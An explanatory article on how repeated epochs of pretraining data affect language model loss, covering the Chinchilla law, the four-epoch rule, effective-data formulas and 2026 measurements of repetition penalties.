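# What repeated training on the same data teaches language models

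## Epochs, loss and the ways to measure what a repeat teaches

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it learns nearly everything it can do from the text its developers train it on. For several years, developers of large models passed over most of that text only once. Now they often pass over it twice, four times or more, because good text has become scarce relative to the computing power available to process it. This raises practical questions, such as how many passes help and how many do harm. It is harder to explain why a newer model might gain more than an older one from a second pass over the same page. The newer model may have improved by degrees, or it may be able to learn from repetition in a way the older model could not. The answer depends on what an experimenter measures and what they compare it with.

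### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, such as common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 96 gigabytes of web pages, which came to 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token (roughly four letters in English). The model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The models in that study had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and by 2022 the largest language models had more than 500 billion.

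In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and it does this for billions or trillions of positions. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token: 0.69 nats if p was one half, 3.0 nats if p was one in twenty. Averaged over many tokens this gives a loss in nats per token, a figure that shifts with the tokenizer, since a long token is harder to guess than a short one. Many studies therefore convert it to bits per byte:

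bits per byte = (nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A loss of 3.0 nats at 4.2 bytes per token is 1.03 bits per byte. The conversion matters because bytes per token vary with vocabulary size. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. The converted figure is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though researchers often say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the model's loss in bits on each token. Comparing losses within one study is safe enough, but comparisons between papers deserve suspicion.

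An epoch is one full pass over the training data. If the data contain U unique tokens and the run lasts R epochs, the model processes D = R × U training tokens. Four epochs contain three repeats because the first pass is not a repeat, though papers differ in their notation for this.

Training loss is the loss on the text the model trains on, and held-out loss is the loss on text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, held out 660 million tokens. During the first epoch the two are nearly equal, because the model predicts each batch before training on it. From the second epoch on, the two diverge because the model is predicting text it has already trained on. A low training loss may then mean that the model predicts language well, or only that it has memorized the training text. When held-out loss rises while training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting.

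Developers usually limit overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps reinforcing it. With a typical learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each parameter shrinks by one part in ten thousand per step. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.1 as the standard setting and reports that raising it to 1.0 cut the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70%. The number of epochs a model tolerates therefore depends on how its developers limited overfitting.

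### The Chinchilla law

Developers with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best split. They summarised the results in a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built on its advice:

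L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other five letters are constants fitted to the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. A/N^α is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second as D grows.

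The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. Their corrected law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two penalties are 0.08 each and the predicted loss is 1.97. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its penalty for size is smaller (0.05) but its penalty for data is larger (0.13), which gives a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla should therefore perform better with similar training compute, and it did. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with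 60.0% for Gopher.

Training a model takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues derived this by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A repeated token therefore takes as much computation as a new one.

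Minimising L for a given C yields the well-known rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule changes little with scale because α and β are nearly equal. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the corrected constants the exponent is about −0.025, so a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by only a sixth. The uncorrected constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which does not match how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla. The rule also accounts only for training compute. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one far past 20 tokens per parameter, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because it is cheaper to run. This increases the amount of text they need.

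The law requires every token in D to be new. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that all their analysis runs used less than one epoch of data, and they relied on this to use training loss in place of held-out loss. The full Chinchilla run, however, went through its small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. The law can't be used to estimate how much such repeats help, because setting D = R × U counts them as new text and setting D = U assumes they have no benefit.

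### The single pass and its decline

Language models were once commonly trained for many epochs. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, listed 100 epochs for GPT and 40 for BERT, two influential early models, and argued that this wasted computing power when more web pages were easy to collect. In one test, a model with 45 million parameters trained for ten epochs on 45 million tokens, while an identical model trained for one epoch on 450 million. The second model matched the first's best loss after 20,000 steps instead of 65,000. Komatsuzaki also saw no overfitting in a single epoch, since every training sample is then in effect new text from the same source as the test data. Dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly disabling parts of the network during training, only slowed the model's progress.

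The habit also suited the scaling advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a larger compute budget should go mostly into larger models, with data growing as C^0.27, where C is compute. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore required only about 6 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, data grows roughly as the square root of compute, so the same increase requires about 32 times as much text, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens.

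Compute has been growing faster than the supply of good text, and the shortage is worse in some areas than in others. Lovelace and colleagues note that aggressive quality filters discard most of what developers collect, and that the whole stock of text may be small in mathematics, code and less common languages. For Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, a filtered web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Experiments in the same paper led to the rule that about four epochs on the same data do little harm. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 100 million tokens would be enough for a model of 5 million parameters.

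### Two baselines for one repeated run

Komatsuzaki's finding that new text is better than repeated text is compatible with the result from Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters whose held-out loss fell throughout 4.25 epochs of training. Galactica's falling loss suggests that further passes were better than stopping, and repeating text is usually both better than stopping and worse than training on new text. As Muennighoff and colleagues observed, Galactica's developers had no comparison run on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much better the model would have been if trained on new text instead.

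*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares repeated training with two baselines on the same models. The data-matched baseline is one pass over the same U tokens. The repeated run uses R times as much compute, so this comparison shows whether continuing past the first pass was worthwhile. The compute-matched baseline is one pass over D fresh tokens with the same compute as the repeated run, and it shows what was lost because the text was not new.

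Their model of 252 million parameters was trained on U = 1 billion tokens of web text with R = 4, so D = 4 billion. One pass takes about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, and four take about 6 × 10^18. The held-out loss is 1.0837 bits per byte after one pass and 1.0072 after four, a drop of 0.0765. A model of the same size trained once on 4 billion fresh tokens reaches 0.9955. Repeating data instead of using fresh tokens therefore raises the loss by 0.0117 bits per byte, or a little over 1%.

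To put the gain in units of text, Chai and Xiong drew a curve of loss against fresh tokens and looked for the point where it reaches 1.0072. That point, the effective data of the repeated run, lies at about 3.15 billion tokens. The value of a repeated token is then

(effective data − U) / (D − U) = (3.15 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.72

A value of 1 would mean that repeats were as good as new text, and 0 that they were worthless. The figure is approximate, since other plausible shapes for the curve put it between 0.64 and 0.75. It is also an average over all three repeats, whose value declined from 0.93 for the second pass alone. The models were trained without weight decay, so other training settings could give different values.

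The choice of baseline can even reverse a verdict on model size. These are the held-out losses, in bits per byte, for three of the sizes that Chai and Xiong trained:

| Parameters | One pass, 1 billion tokens | Four passes, same tokens | One pass, 4 billion fresh tokens | Value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 1.1343 | 1.0668 | 1.0605 | 0.81 |
| 252 million | 1.0837 | 1.0072 | 0.9955 | 0.72 |
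| 1 billion | 1.0696 | 0.9791 | 0.9553 | 0.59 |

The largest model gains the most from going from one pass to four. Its loss falls by 0.0905, compared with 0.0675 for the smallest model. It also ends up furthest from the loss it would have reached on fresh text, with a gap of 0.0238 compared with 0.0063. Someone who reads only the first two columns of losses will therefore conclude that larger models make better use of repetition, while reading only the last two leads to the opposite conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that larger models also gain more from fresh text, so a larger gain from repeats doesn't by itself show that they are especially good at learning from repetition.

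More passes over the data do not always help. For the 252-million-parameter model, held-out loss was lowest at eight epochs among the counts tried, at 0.9988. It rose to 1.0076 at 16 epochs, about the same as at four epochs but with four times the compute.

### What "learning more from a repeat" can mean

When people say that one model learns more than another from seeing a text again, they may mean any of three things. One is that its held-out loss, the loss on text it never trained on, drops more. This drop measures generalization, and the table above records it.

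A model can also learn more from each repeat by memorizing faster. Suppose a web page contains a plumber's telephone number. A model that can complete the number after two exposures has taken more from each one than a model that needs ten, but it may be no better at predicting other pages. Researchers test for memorization by prompting a model with the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word, or by comparing its loss on seen and unseen text. The gap between those losses can mislead on its own. When Chai and Xiong replayed each block of text eight times in a row to a model of 511 million parameters, the gap was 0.005 bits per byte, compared with 0.10 when the repeats were spread over eight epochs, but the loss on unseen text was worse.

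In the last meaning, the model gains an ability it lacked. It fails at some kind of problem, trains further on the same examples, and then solves new problems of that kind. Held-out loss detects this poorly because it averages over all tokens. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to zero, the average falls by 0.0003 nats, or about 0.0001 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong treat any difference below 0.002 as unresolved.

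Test scores have the opposite fault and can make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 35%, and most of the rise comes late. To show that repetition produced a new ability, an experimenter should report the underlying probabilities along with the score, and check that the ability does not appear just as readily when the same model is trained on fresh text with the same compute.

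## The 2023 experiments behind the four-epoch rule

The rule that about four epochs do little harm comes from experiments that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 and extended for a journal in 2025. They trained more than 400 models, from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the text came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They always repeated the whole dataset and reshuffled it after each epoch, so the results do not carry over directly to training mixes that repeat some pages more than others. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, which kept the kind of text the same from run to run. They also continued training some models after held-out loss began to rise, to see how bad overfitting could get.

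Some runs held compute fixed and reduced the amount of unique text, to measure how much repetition hurts performance. Others held the text fixed and added compute, to measure how much a model can learn from the same text.

### The same compute with less text

For the runs with fixed compute, the team trained models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter: 55 billion tokens for 2.8 billion parameters, 84 billion for 4.2 billion, and 178 billion for 8.7 billion. They then reduced the amount of unique text in steps, so that the same number of training tokens took 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 or 44 epochs. The single-epoch run at each size is the baseline for the others.

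The largest model, after four passes over 44 billion tokens, finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% above that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Half a percent sounds smaller than it is, because most of the loss is the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of text removes. The team's single-pass law for C4 is

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

and at this scale the data term contributes only about 0.16 nats. By that law, a rise of 0.5%, or about 0.011 nats, is what the model would lose if its fresh text shrank from 178 billion tokens to just under 150 billion. Each repeated token was then worth a little under 0.8 of a fresh one, which lies within the range of 0.59 to 0.81 that Chai and Xiong found for four epochs on much smaller models. That is still a good return on text that a developer already has.

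The team also ran the models on 19 language tasks and rescaled each score so that 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect result. These are the averages:

| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion | 8.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Scores do not differ consistently between one epoch and four, but they are too noisy to show a small difference, because the single-epoch average for the middle model size has a standard error of 1.7 points. Scores are clearly lower at every size by 14 epochs, and about 30% lower by 44. The team repeated the whole comparison on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, and found the same pattern.

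### The formula for effective data

To predict the loss for other numbers of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues started from one assumption: every pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before it. If the first pass is worth U tokens, the second is worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the effective data D' is the sum

D' = U[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

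This is a geometric series, and it adds up to

D' = U[1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))]

Now write k for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/k), which gives the formula in its usual form:

D' = U[1 + k(1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

The approximation adds little error. In the paper's example, each pass over the data is worth a quarter less than the one before, so five epochs are worth 3.05 passes over fresh data by the exact series and 3.21 by the smooth formula.

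The team put D' in place of D in their single-pass law and fitted k to 182 of their runs. The result was 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. (The main text of the paper gives the loss per repeat as 1 − 1/k, which would be over 90%. That is a slip, and the derivation in the appendix has it right.) With k rounded to 15, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Average value of a repeated token | Worth of one more pass |
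|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

The four-epoch rule reflects the formula's estimate that four epochs on the same data lose less than a tenth of the benefit of four passes over fresh data. Sixteen epochs lose about a third of the benefit of sixteen fresh passes. However long training continues, the total benefit never exceeds that of k + 1, or 16, fresh passes, so under this formula repeating a trillion tokens can never help more than training once on 16 trillion fresh tokens.

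The team describe k as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which reuses the formula, keeps the term. The term is loose, because after k repeats a further pass is worth 1/e of a fresh one, or 37%. A pass falls to half its original value sooner, after k × ln 2 repeats, which is about 10. The average value of all the repeats so far falls to one half much later, at about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong found that this average reached one half at only four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten for models trained on 300. Their models were small and had no weight decay, which may account for part of the difference.

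### Models too large for their data

The second half of the formula deals with parameters. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a billion tokens or on one. That can't be right, because a model with 1 billion parameters can already learn everything there is to learn from one token.

Muennighoff and colleagues therefore discounted parameters in the same way as tokens. Let N₀ be the compute-optimal number of parameters for one pass over the unique text, which is about U/20. A larger model, with N parameters, then has an effective size of

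N' = N₀[1 + m(1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/m))]

with m ≈ 5.3. For 44 billion tokens N₀ is about 2.2 billion, so a model with 8.7 billion parameters is nearly four times the optimal size, and its effective size is 7.2 billion. No model can have an effective size above 6.3 times N₀.

Because the two discounts work together, a smaller discount on repeated data can fit the runs about as well if the discount on parameters is larger. When the team fitted the exact series instead of the smooth formula, it matched the same runs slightly better, with a loss of only 1% per repeat (a k of about 95) and a much steeper discount on parameters. Lovelace and colleagues later refitted the smooth formula to several sets of runs. For their own models, they obtained a k of 7.8 at standard weight decay and 14 at ten times that setting. For the 2023 runs, they obtained 24 without the discount on parameters and 39 with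 it.

This uncertainty has little effect on the four-epoch rule. Four epochs are worth 3.5 fresh passes if k is 7.8 and 3.9 if it is 39. But the value of sixteen epochs ranges from 7.6 to 13.4 fresh passes, and the ceiling from about 9 to 40. Forecasts that depend on the ceiling of 16 therefore need more caution than advice to repeat a dataset four times.

### The same text with more compute

In the runs with fixed text, the team used 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion unique tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. They trained 93 models on the smallest dataset. One with about 7 million parameters, close to the best size for a single pass, ended with a loss of 8.10, while the best run reached 3.72 with roughly 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs. The improvement was smaller on the larger datasets, where the loss fell from 6.10 to 3.26 with 400 million tokens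 and from 4.36 to 2.86 with 1.5 billion.

The gain was large partly because the starting point was so poor. Random guessing among the 50,257 vocabulary tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the model at 8.10 had barely begun to learn. The paper reports that the gain on the smallest dataset took about 7,000 times more compute, though 60 times the parameters and 60 times the epochs multiply to only 3,600. Either way, a model trained for a single pass over a small dataset misses much of what it could learn from the text.

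Web collections contain many duplicate passages, which might have affected the best number of epochs. To check, the team trained models of 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens with and without the duplicates. The best number was 59 epochs in both cases. This is consistent with the four-epoch rule, because repeats are nearly as good as new text up to about four epochs but can keep lowering the loss after that, as they did on this small dataset.

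A developer with a fixed dataset and growing compute has to divide the extra compute between a larger model and more epochs. In the fitted formula, excess parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens do, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised adding epochs somewhat faster than parameters. They tested this with two models that used the same compute, 9.3 × 10^21 operations, and the same 25 billion unique tokens. Their split, with 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for the Chinchilla split, with 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs. The smaller model also did better on the language tasks, averaging 25.9 against 23.5, but more than half of that difference comes from a single test with 56 questions.

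Lovelace and colleagues found a problem with the basis for this advice. The 2023 team had fitted the single-pass part of their formula to data points from the Chinchilla study, not to their own runs, and it explained only 71% of the variation in loss among their own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to 29 of those runs, it explained 99%. The constant m rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount on parameters, and the advice reversed to larger models and fewer epochs. The direct evidence for the original advice is a single comparison between the two trained models, in which the smaller one did 0.7% better.

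### Code in place of missing text

Developers who run short of text can also train on other material. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing between 10% and 90% of the C4 text with Python code. They compared the models' scores on language tasks instead of their loss, because a model trained on fewer web pages will predict web pages worse even if it is no worse at anything else.

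With half the tokens replaced by code, the average score was 23.8, up from 22.1 for C4 alone. At 90% code it fell to 19.3. Most of the gain from using half code came from bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of people and objects in short stories. Models trained only on C4, whose creators had removed everything that resembled code, scored zero on bAbI, while models trained on half code scored 23.2. Without bAbI, the averages are 23.4 for C4 alone and 23.8 for half code, a difference within the noise. Code could therefore replace half of the English text without measurably hurting performance on these tasks, and it improved one skill that models had not learned from the English text.

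The team combined this with the four-epoch rule. A developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens. The team expected these to be about as good as eight times as much unique data. This estimate multiplies two separate findings, and by the team's own formula the four epochs contribute a factor of 3.7, which doubling the dataset raises to 7.4.

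Repeating better text can also beat a single pass over a larger, unfiltered dataset. The team kept the quarter of C4 that a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict most easily, about 44 billion tokens, and trained on it for nearly two epochs. This raised the average score from 22.2 to 25.3 at 4.2 billion parameters, but the filter made no difference at 2.8 billion.

### Loss that rises

In the formula, effective data can only grow with the number of epochs, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off. In some of the team's own runs, the actual loss rose. In the equal-compute comparison, it turned upward partway through the 44-epoch runs, and the authors acknowledge that the formula greatly underestimates the final loss of those runs. On 100 million tokens, several models became worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again, a pattern called double descent. Too many parameters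 could raise the loss even in a single pass over those tokens, where models with more than 2 billion parameters ended with a much higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

The team removed most of these runs before fitting k. They also tried an alternative formula in which excess epochs and parameters can raise the loss, and fitted it to 296 runs, compared with 182 for the main fit. It predicted that the benefit of repetition would fade much more slowly than it did in the experiments, so they kept the original formula.

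They argue that a developer can stop training when the loss levels off or remove the excess parameters. They also suspected that better training settings would prevent the loss from rising. One method of choosing settings such as the learning rate made the loss even higher, but they did not test stronger regularization, such as dropout. They name this dependence on training settings as a limitation.

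In these experiments, as in most pretraining, the learning rate declines on a schedule that the developer sets in advance. This complicates stopping early, because the developer has to choose the number of epochs before seeing the loss rise. The formula can predict that another pass will gain almost nothing, but not that it will make the model worse, which is why Lovelace and colleagues later added a separate penalty for repetition.

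## The 2026 measurements of when another epoch stops helping

Researchers in 2026 replaced the single discount in the 2023 formula with two separate effects. Another pass teaches the model something, much as new text would, but also makes it overfit a little more. The best number of epochs is the point after which the harm from another pass outweighs the benefit. Most disagreements in this work are about how that number changes as the model or dataset grows.

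### Benefit and harm as separate terms

Lovelace and colleagues isolated the harm by subtraction. They fitted the Chinchilla law to runs of one epoch, used it to predict the loss of longer runs as if every repeated token were new, and subtracted the prediction from the loss they observed. The remainder grew with the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds it to the Chinchilla formula as one extra term:

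L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

The third term counts all R × U training tokens at full value, so each repeat lowers it further. The last term represents the harm from repetition. It is zero for a single epoch and rises in proportion to the number of repeats and to the number of parameters per unique token. P is the only new constant, and it was 0.023 nats at the standard weight decay of 0.1.

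The team trained models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web collection. Only models of up to 500 million parameters, on up to 800 million unique tokens, trained for more than one epoch, and the longest runs lasted 16. The one-constant law explained 95% of the variation in loss among these multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula refitted to the same runs. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, which the team did not use to design the new law, the new law explained 94% and the 2023 formula 87%.

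A version with four constants explained 99% for the FineWeb runs. In that version the harm grows as (R − 1)^1.68, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples it. Its constants give these values, in nats, for a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Loss from limited data | Harm from repetition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
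| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The second epoch does almost no harm. Going from eight epochs to sixteen still lowers the data term by 0.15, but it adds 0.35 of harm, so this model does best at about eight epochs.

The existence of the harm is more certain than how steeply it grows. The exponent was 1.72 when the team repeated the study on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered collection, and 1.57 with ten times the weight decay. It was only 1.04 on the 2023 runs, which means the harm grew almost linearly.

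### Training the run that each law predicts to be best

A formula with more constants usually matches the data it was fitted to more closely, so the team put the laws to a harder test. For a given dataset and amount of compute, they used each law to predict the best model size and number of epochs, then trained all of those models. The table gives the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

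| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla law | 2023 formula | Four-constant law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 25.31 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500 million, 7) | 22.90 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 18.95 (390 million, 8) | 18.65 (550 million, 6) | 18.48 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 20.44 (700 million, 10) | 19.34 (950 million, 7) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3) |

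The four-constant law led to the lowest loss in every comparison. In the last row, its choice of 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs gave a loss 0.087 nats, or about 3%, lower than 950 million parameters and seven epochs. This choice was an extrapolation, since the model was more than four times larger than any multi-epoch model used to fit the law. Between the last two rows, compute doubled and the text stayed the same, but the models that followed the two older laws got worse because those laws split the compute badly between parameters and epochs.

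These gaps are well beyond chance, because when the team retrained two of the winning models, their perplexities barely changed (22.91 and 18.52). The benchmark results are much weaker evidence. The four-constant law also had the best average over 19 language tasks, but retraining one model shifted its average by 0.06 bits per byte, about as much as the gap between the laws.

The advice to use larger models has a limit too. For 3 × 10^19 operations on the same 500 million tokens, the law's optimum was 5 billion parameters and two epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model reached with two thirds of the compute. Stronger regularization helped at this point. With a weight decay of 1.0, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs reached 16.63.

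P fell by a factor of 29 across four settings of weight decay, from 0.1 to 3.0, while switching to FineWeb-Edu changed it by only 5%. The training recipe mattered far more than this difference in filtering. Strong weight decay also raises the loss of a single pass, so it is worth using only when compute is plentiful relative to text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues assumed unlimited compute and found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual one.

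### The cost of a repeat, measured directly

The harm in that law is the gap between a measured loss and a predicted one. Chai and Xiong measured both sides. They trained five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, for 1 to 16 epochs. The cost of repetition is the excess loss over the compute-matched baseline, one pass over as many fresh tokens, and across the whole grid it followed

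excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U

This z is the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues used in their simplest law. N includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up about half of the smallest model, and leaving them out makes the penalty from repetition appear to depend on model size in an additional way.

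Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters trains for four epochs on 5 billion unique tokens. Then z = 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the loss ends about 0.012 bits per byte above what 20 billion fresh tokens would have given. That gap is small compared with the 0.057 drop in loss that Chai and Xiong measured when they went from one epoch to four with a model of this size on 4 billion unique tokens. With sixteen epochs, z = 15 × 1/5 = 3, and the loss ends about 0.066 above what 80 billion fresh tokens would have given. Both gaps are extrapolations, since the formula was fitted to models with at most 361 million parameters.

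The exponent of 1.07 means that the penalty grows only slightly faster than the number of repeats. But the penalty is larger than in the earlier study. At 4.2 bytes per token, 0.0203 bits per byte is about 0.059 nats, roughly two and a half times the P of 0.023 that Lovelace and colleagues found at standard weight decay. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which probably explains some of the difference.

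A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every training budget. Later epochs depended on the budget. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeat had dropped to zero or below by the eighth epoch, while with 300 it was still about 0.65. The number of epochs at which repeats are worth half as much as fresh tokens, on average, was roughly

R_half ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

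where D includes the repeats. This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter. In the example with 5 billion unique tokens, D itself grows with each epoch, and the two sides of the formula meet at about six. Four epochs are therefore on the good side of the line and sixteen are far past it.

As tokens per parameter increase, repeated text becomes more valuable relative to fresh text, even though both teach the model less. This happens because the penalty for repetition falls almost in proportion as unique text per parameter grows, while the gain from fresh text falls much more slowly as the model trains longer.

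A value below zero means that the model would have done better to stop after one pass. Of the 80 repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong also had a single pass over the same unique text, 21 ended with a higher loss than that single pass, by as much as 3.2 bits per byte. An effective-data formula cannot produce such a result. Fitted to the whole grid, a formula of that kind missed the measured losses by about 13%, while one with a separate penalty in z missed them by about 3%.

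### Why larger models seem to tolerate fewer epochs

Researchers had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The variable z explains most of the disagreement, because the answer depends on whether the dataset grows with the model. If the dataset stays the same size, z rises in proportion to N. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays constant and z changes only slightly, because embeddings make up a different share of the parameters.

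Chai and Xiong tested both cases with runs outside their main grid. In the first, they trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens and located the number of epochs with the lowest loss:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. But the largest model's loss was 0.50 bits per byte higher after 32 epochs than after one.

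In the second case, the models ranged from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and each had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. A developer who finds the best number of epochs on a small test model can therefore use it for a larger one only if the amount of unique text grows in proportion to the model's size.

An earlier study, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), belongs to the first case. Xue, Fu and colleagues trained T5 models, which fill in gaps in a passage instead of predicting the next word. They trained three model sizes on the same total number of tokens, using about 34 billion unique tokens once, 540 million 64 times or 134 million 256 times. The largest model overfitted the most. When trained on 134 million unique tokens, it did worse than the middle-sized model trained on 540 million, although it used more compute.

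A larger model has more parameters and does more computation on each token, and Xue and colleagues tested the two separately. They halved the parameters while keeping the computation the same by using each layer's parameters twice, and repetition harmed this model less. They then roughly doubled the parameters at similar computation with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. That model overfitted heavily. When they raised the computation two- and fourfold and kept the number of parameters about the same, overfitting did not clearly increase. These results agree with z, which contains the number of parameters but not the computation per token.

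In another comparison, the same team kept the number of epochs at 256 and quadrupled the unique text, and the degradation disappeared. This would also be expected if the penalty were proportional to N/U, though 256 epochs is far more than the 16 in the later grids.

### The order and the kind of text

The order of repeated data can change a model's final loss even when the model, the unique tokens and the number of epochs stay the same. Chai and Xiong gave models the same billion tokens in three orders. Reshuffling the blocks of text between epochs changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each block several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, several times as much as going from one epoch to four usually lowers it. Models evidently learn more from a repeat when they have trained on other text in between.

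When another epoch stops helping also depends on the kind of text. The same researchers trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, using 200 million unique tokens per source. The loss kept falling through at least four epochs on all seven. By the sixteenth, the loss on computer code from GitHub had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. The rise was largest for sources with low entropy, meaning here that a small set of tokens accounts for much of the text. The correlation was strong (−0.89) but rests on only seven sources.

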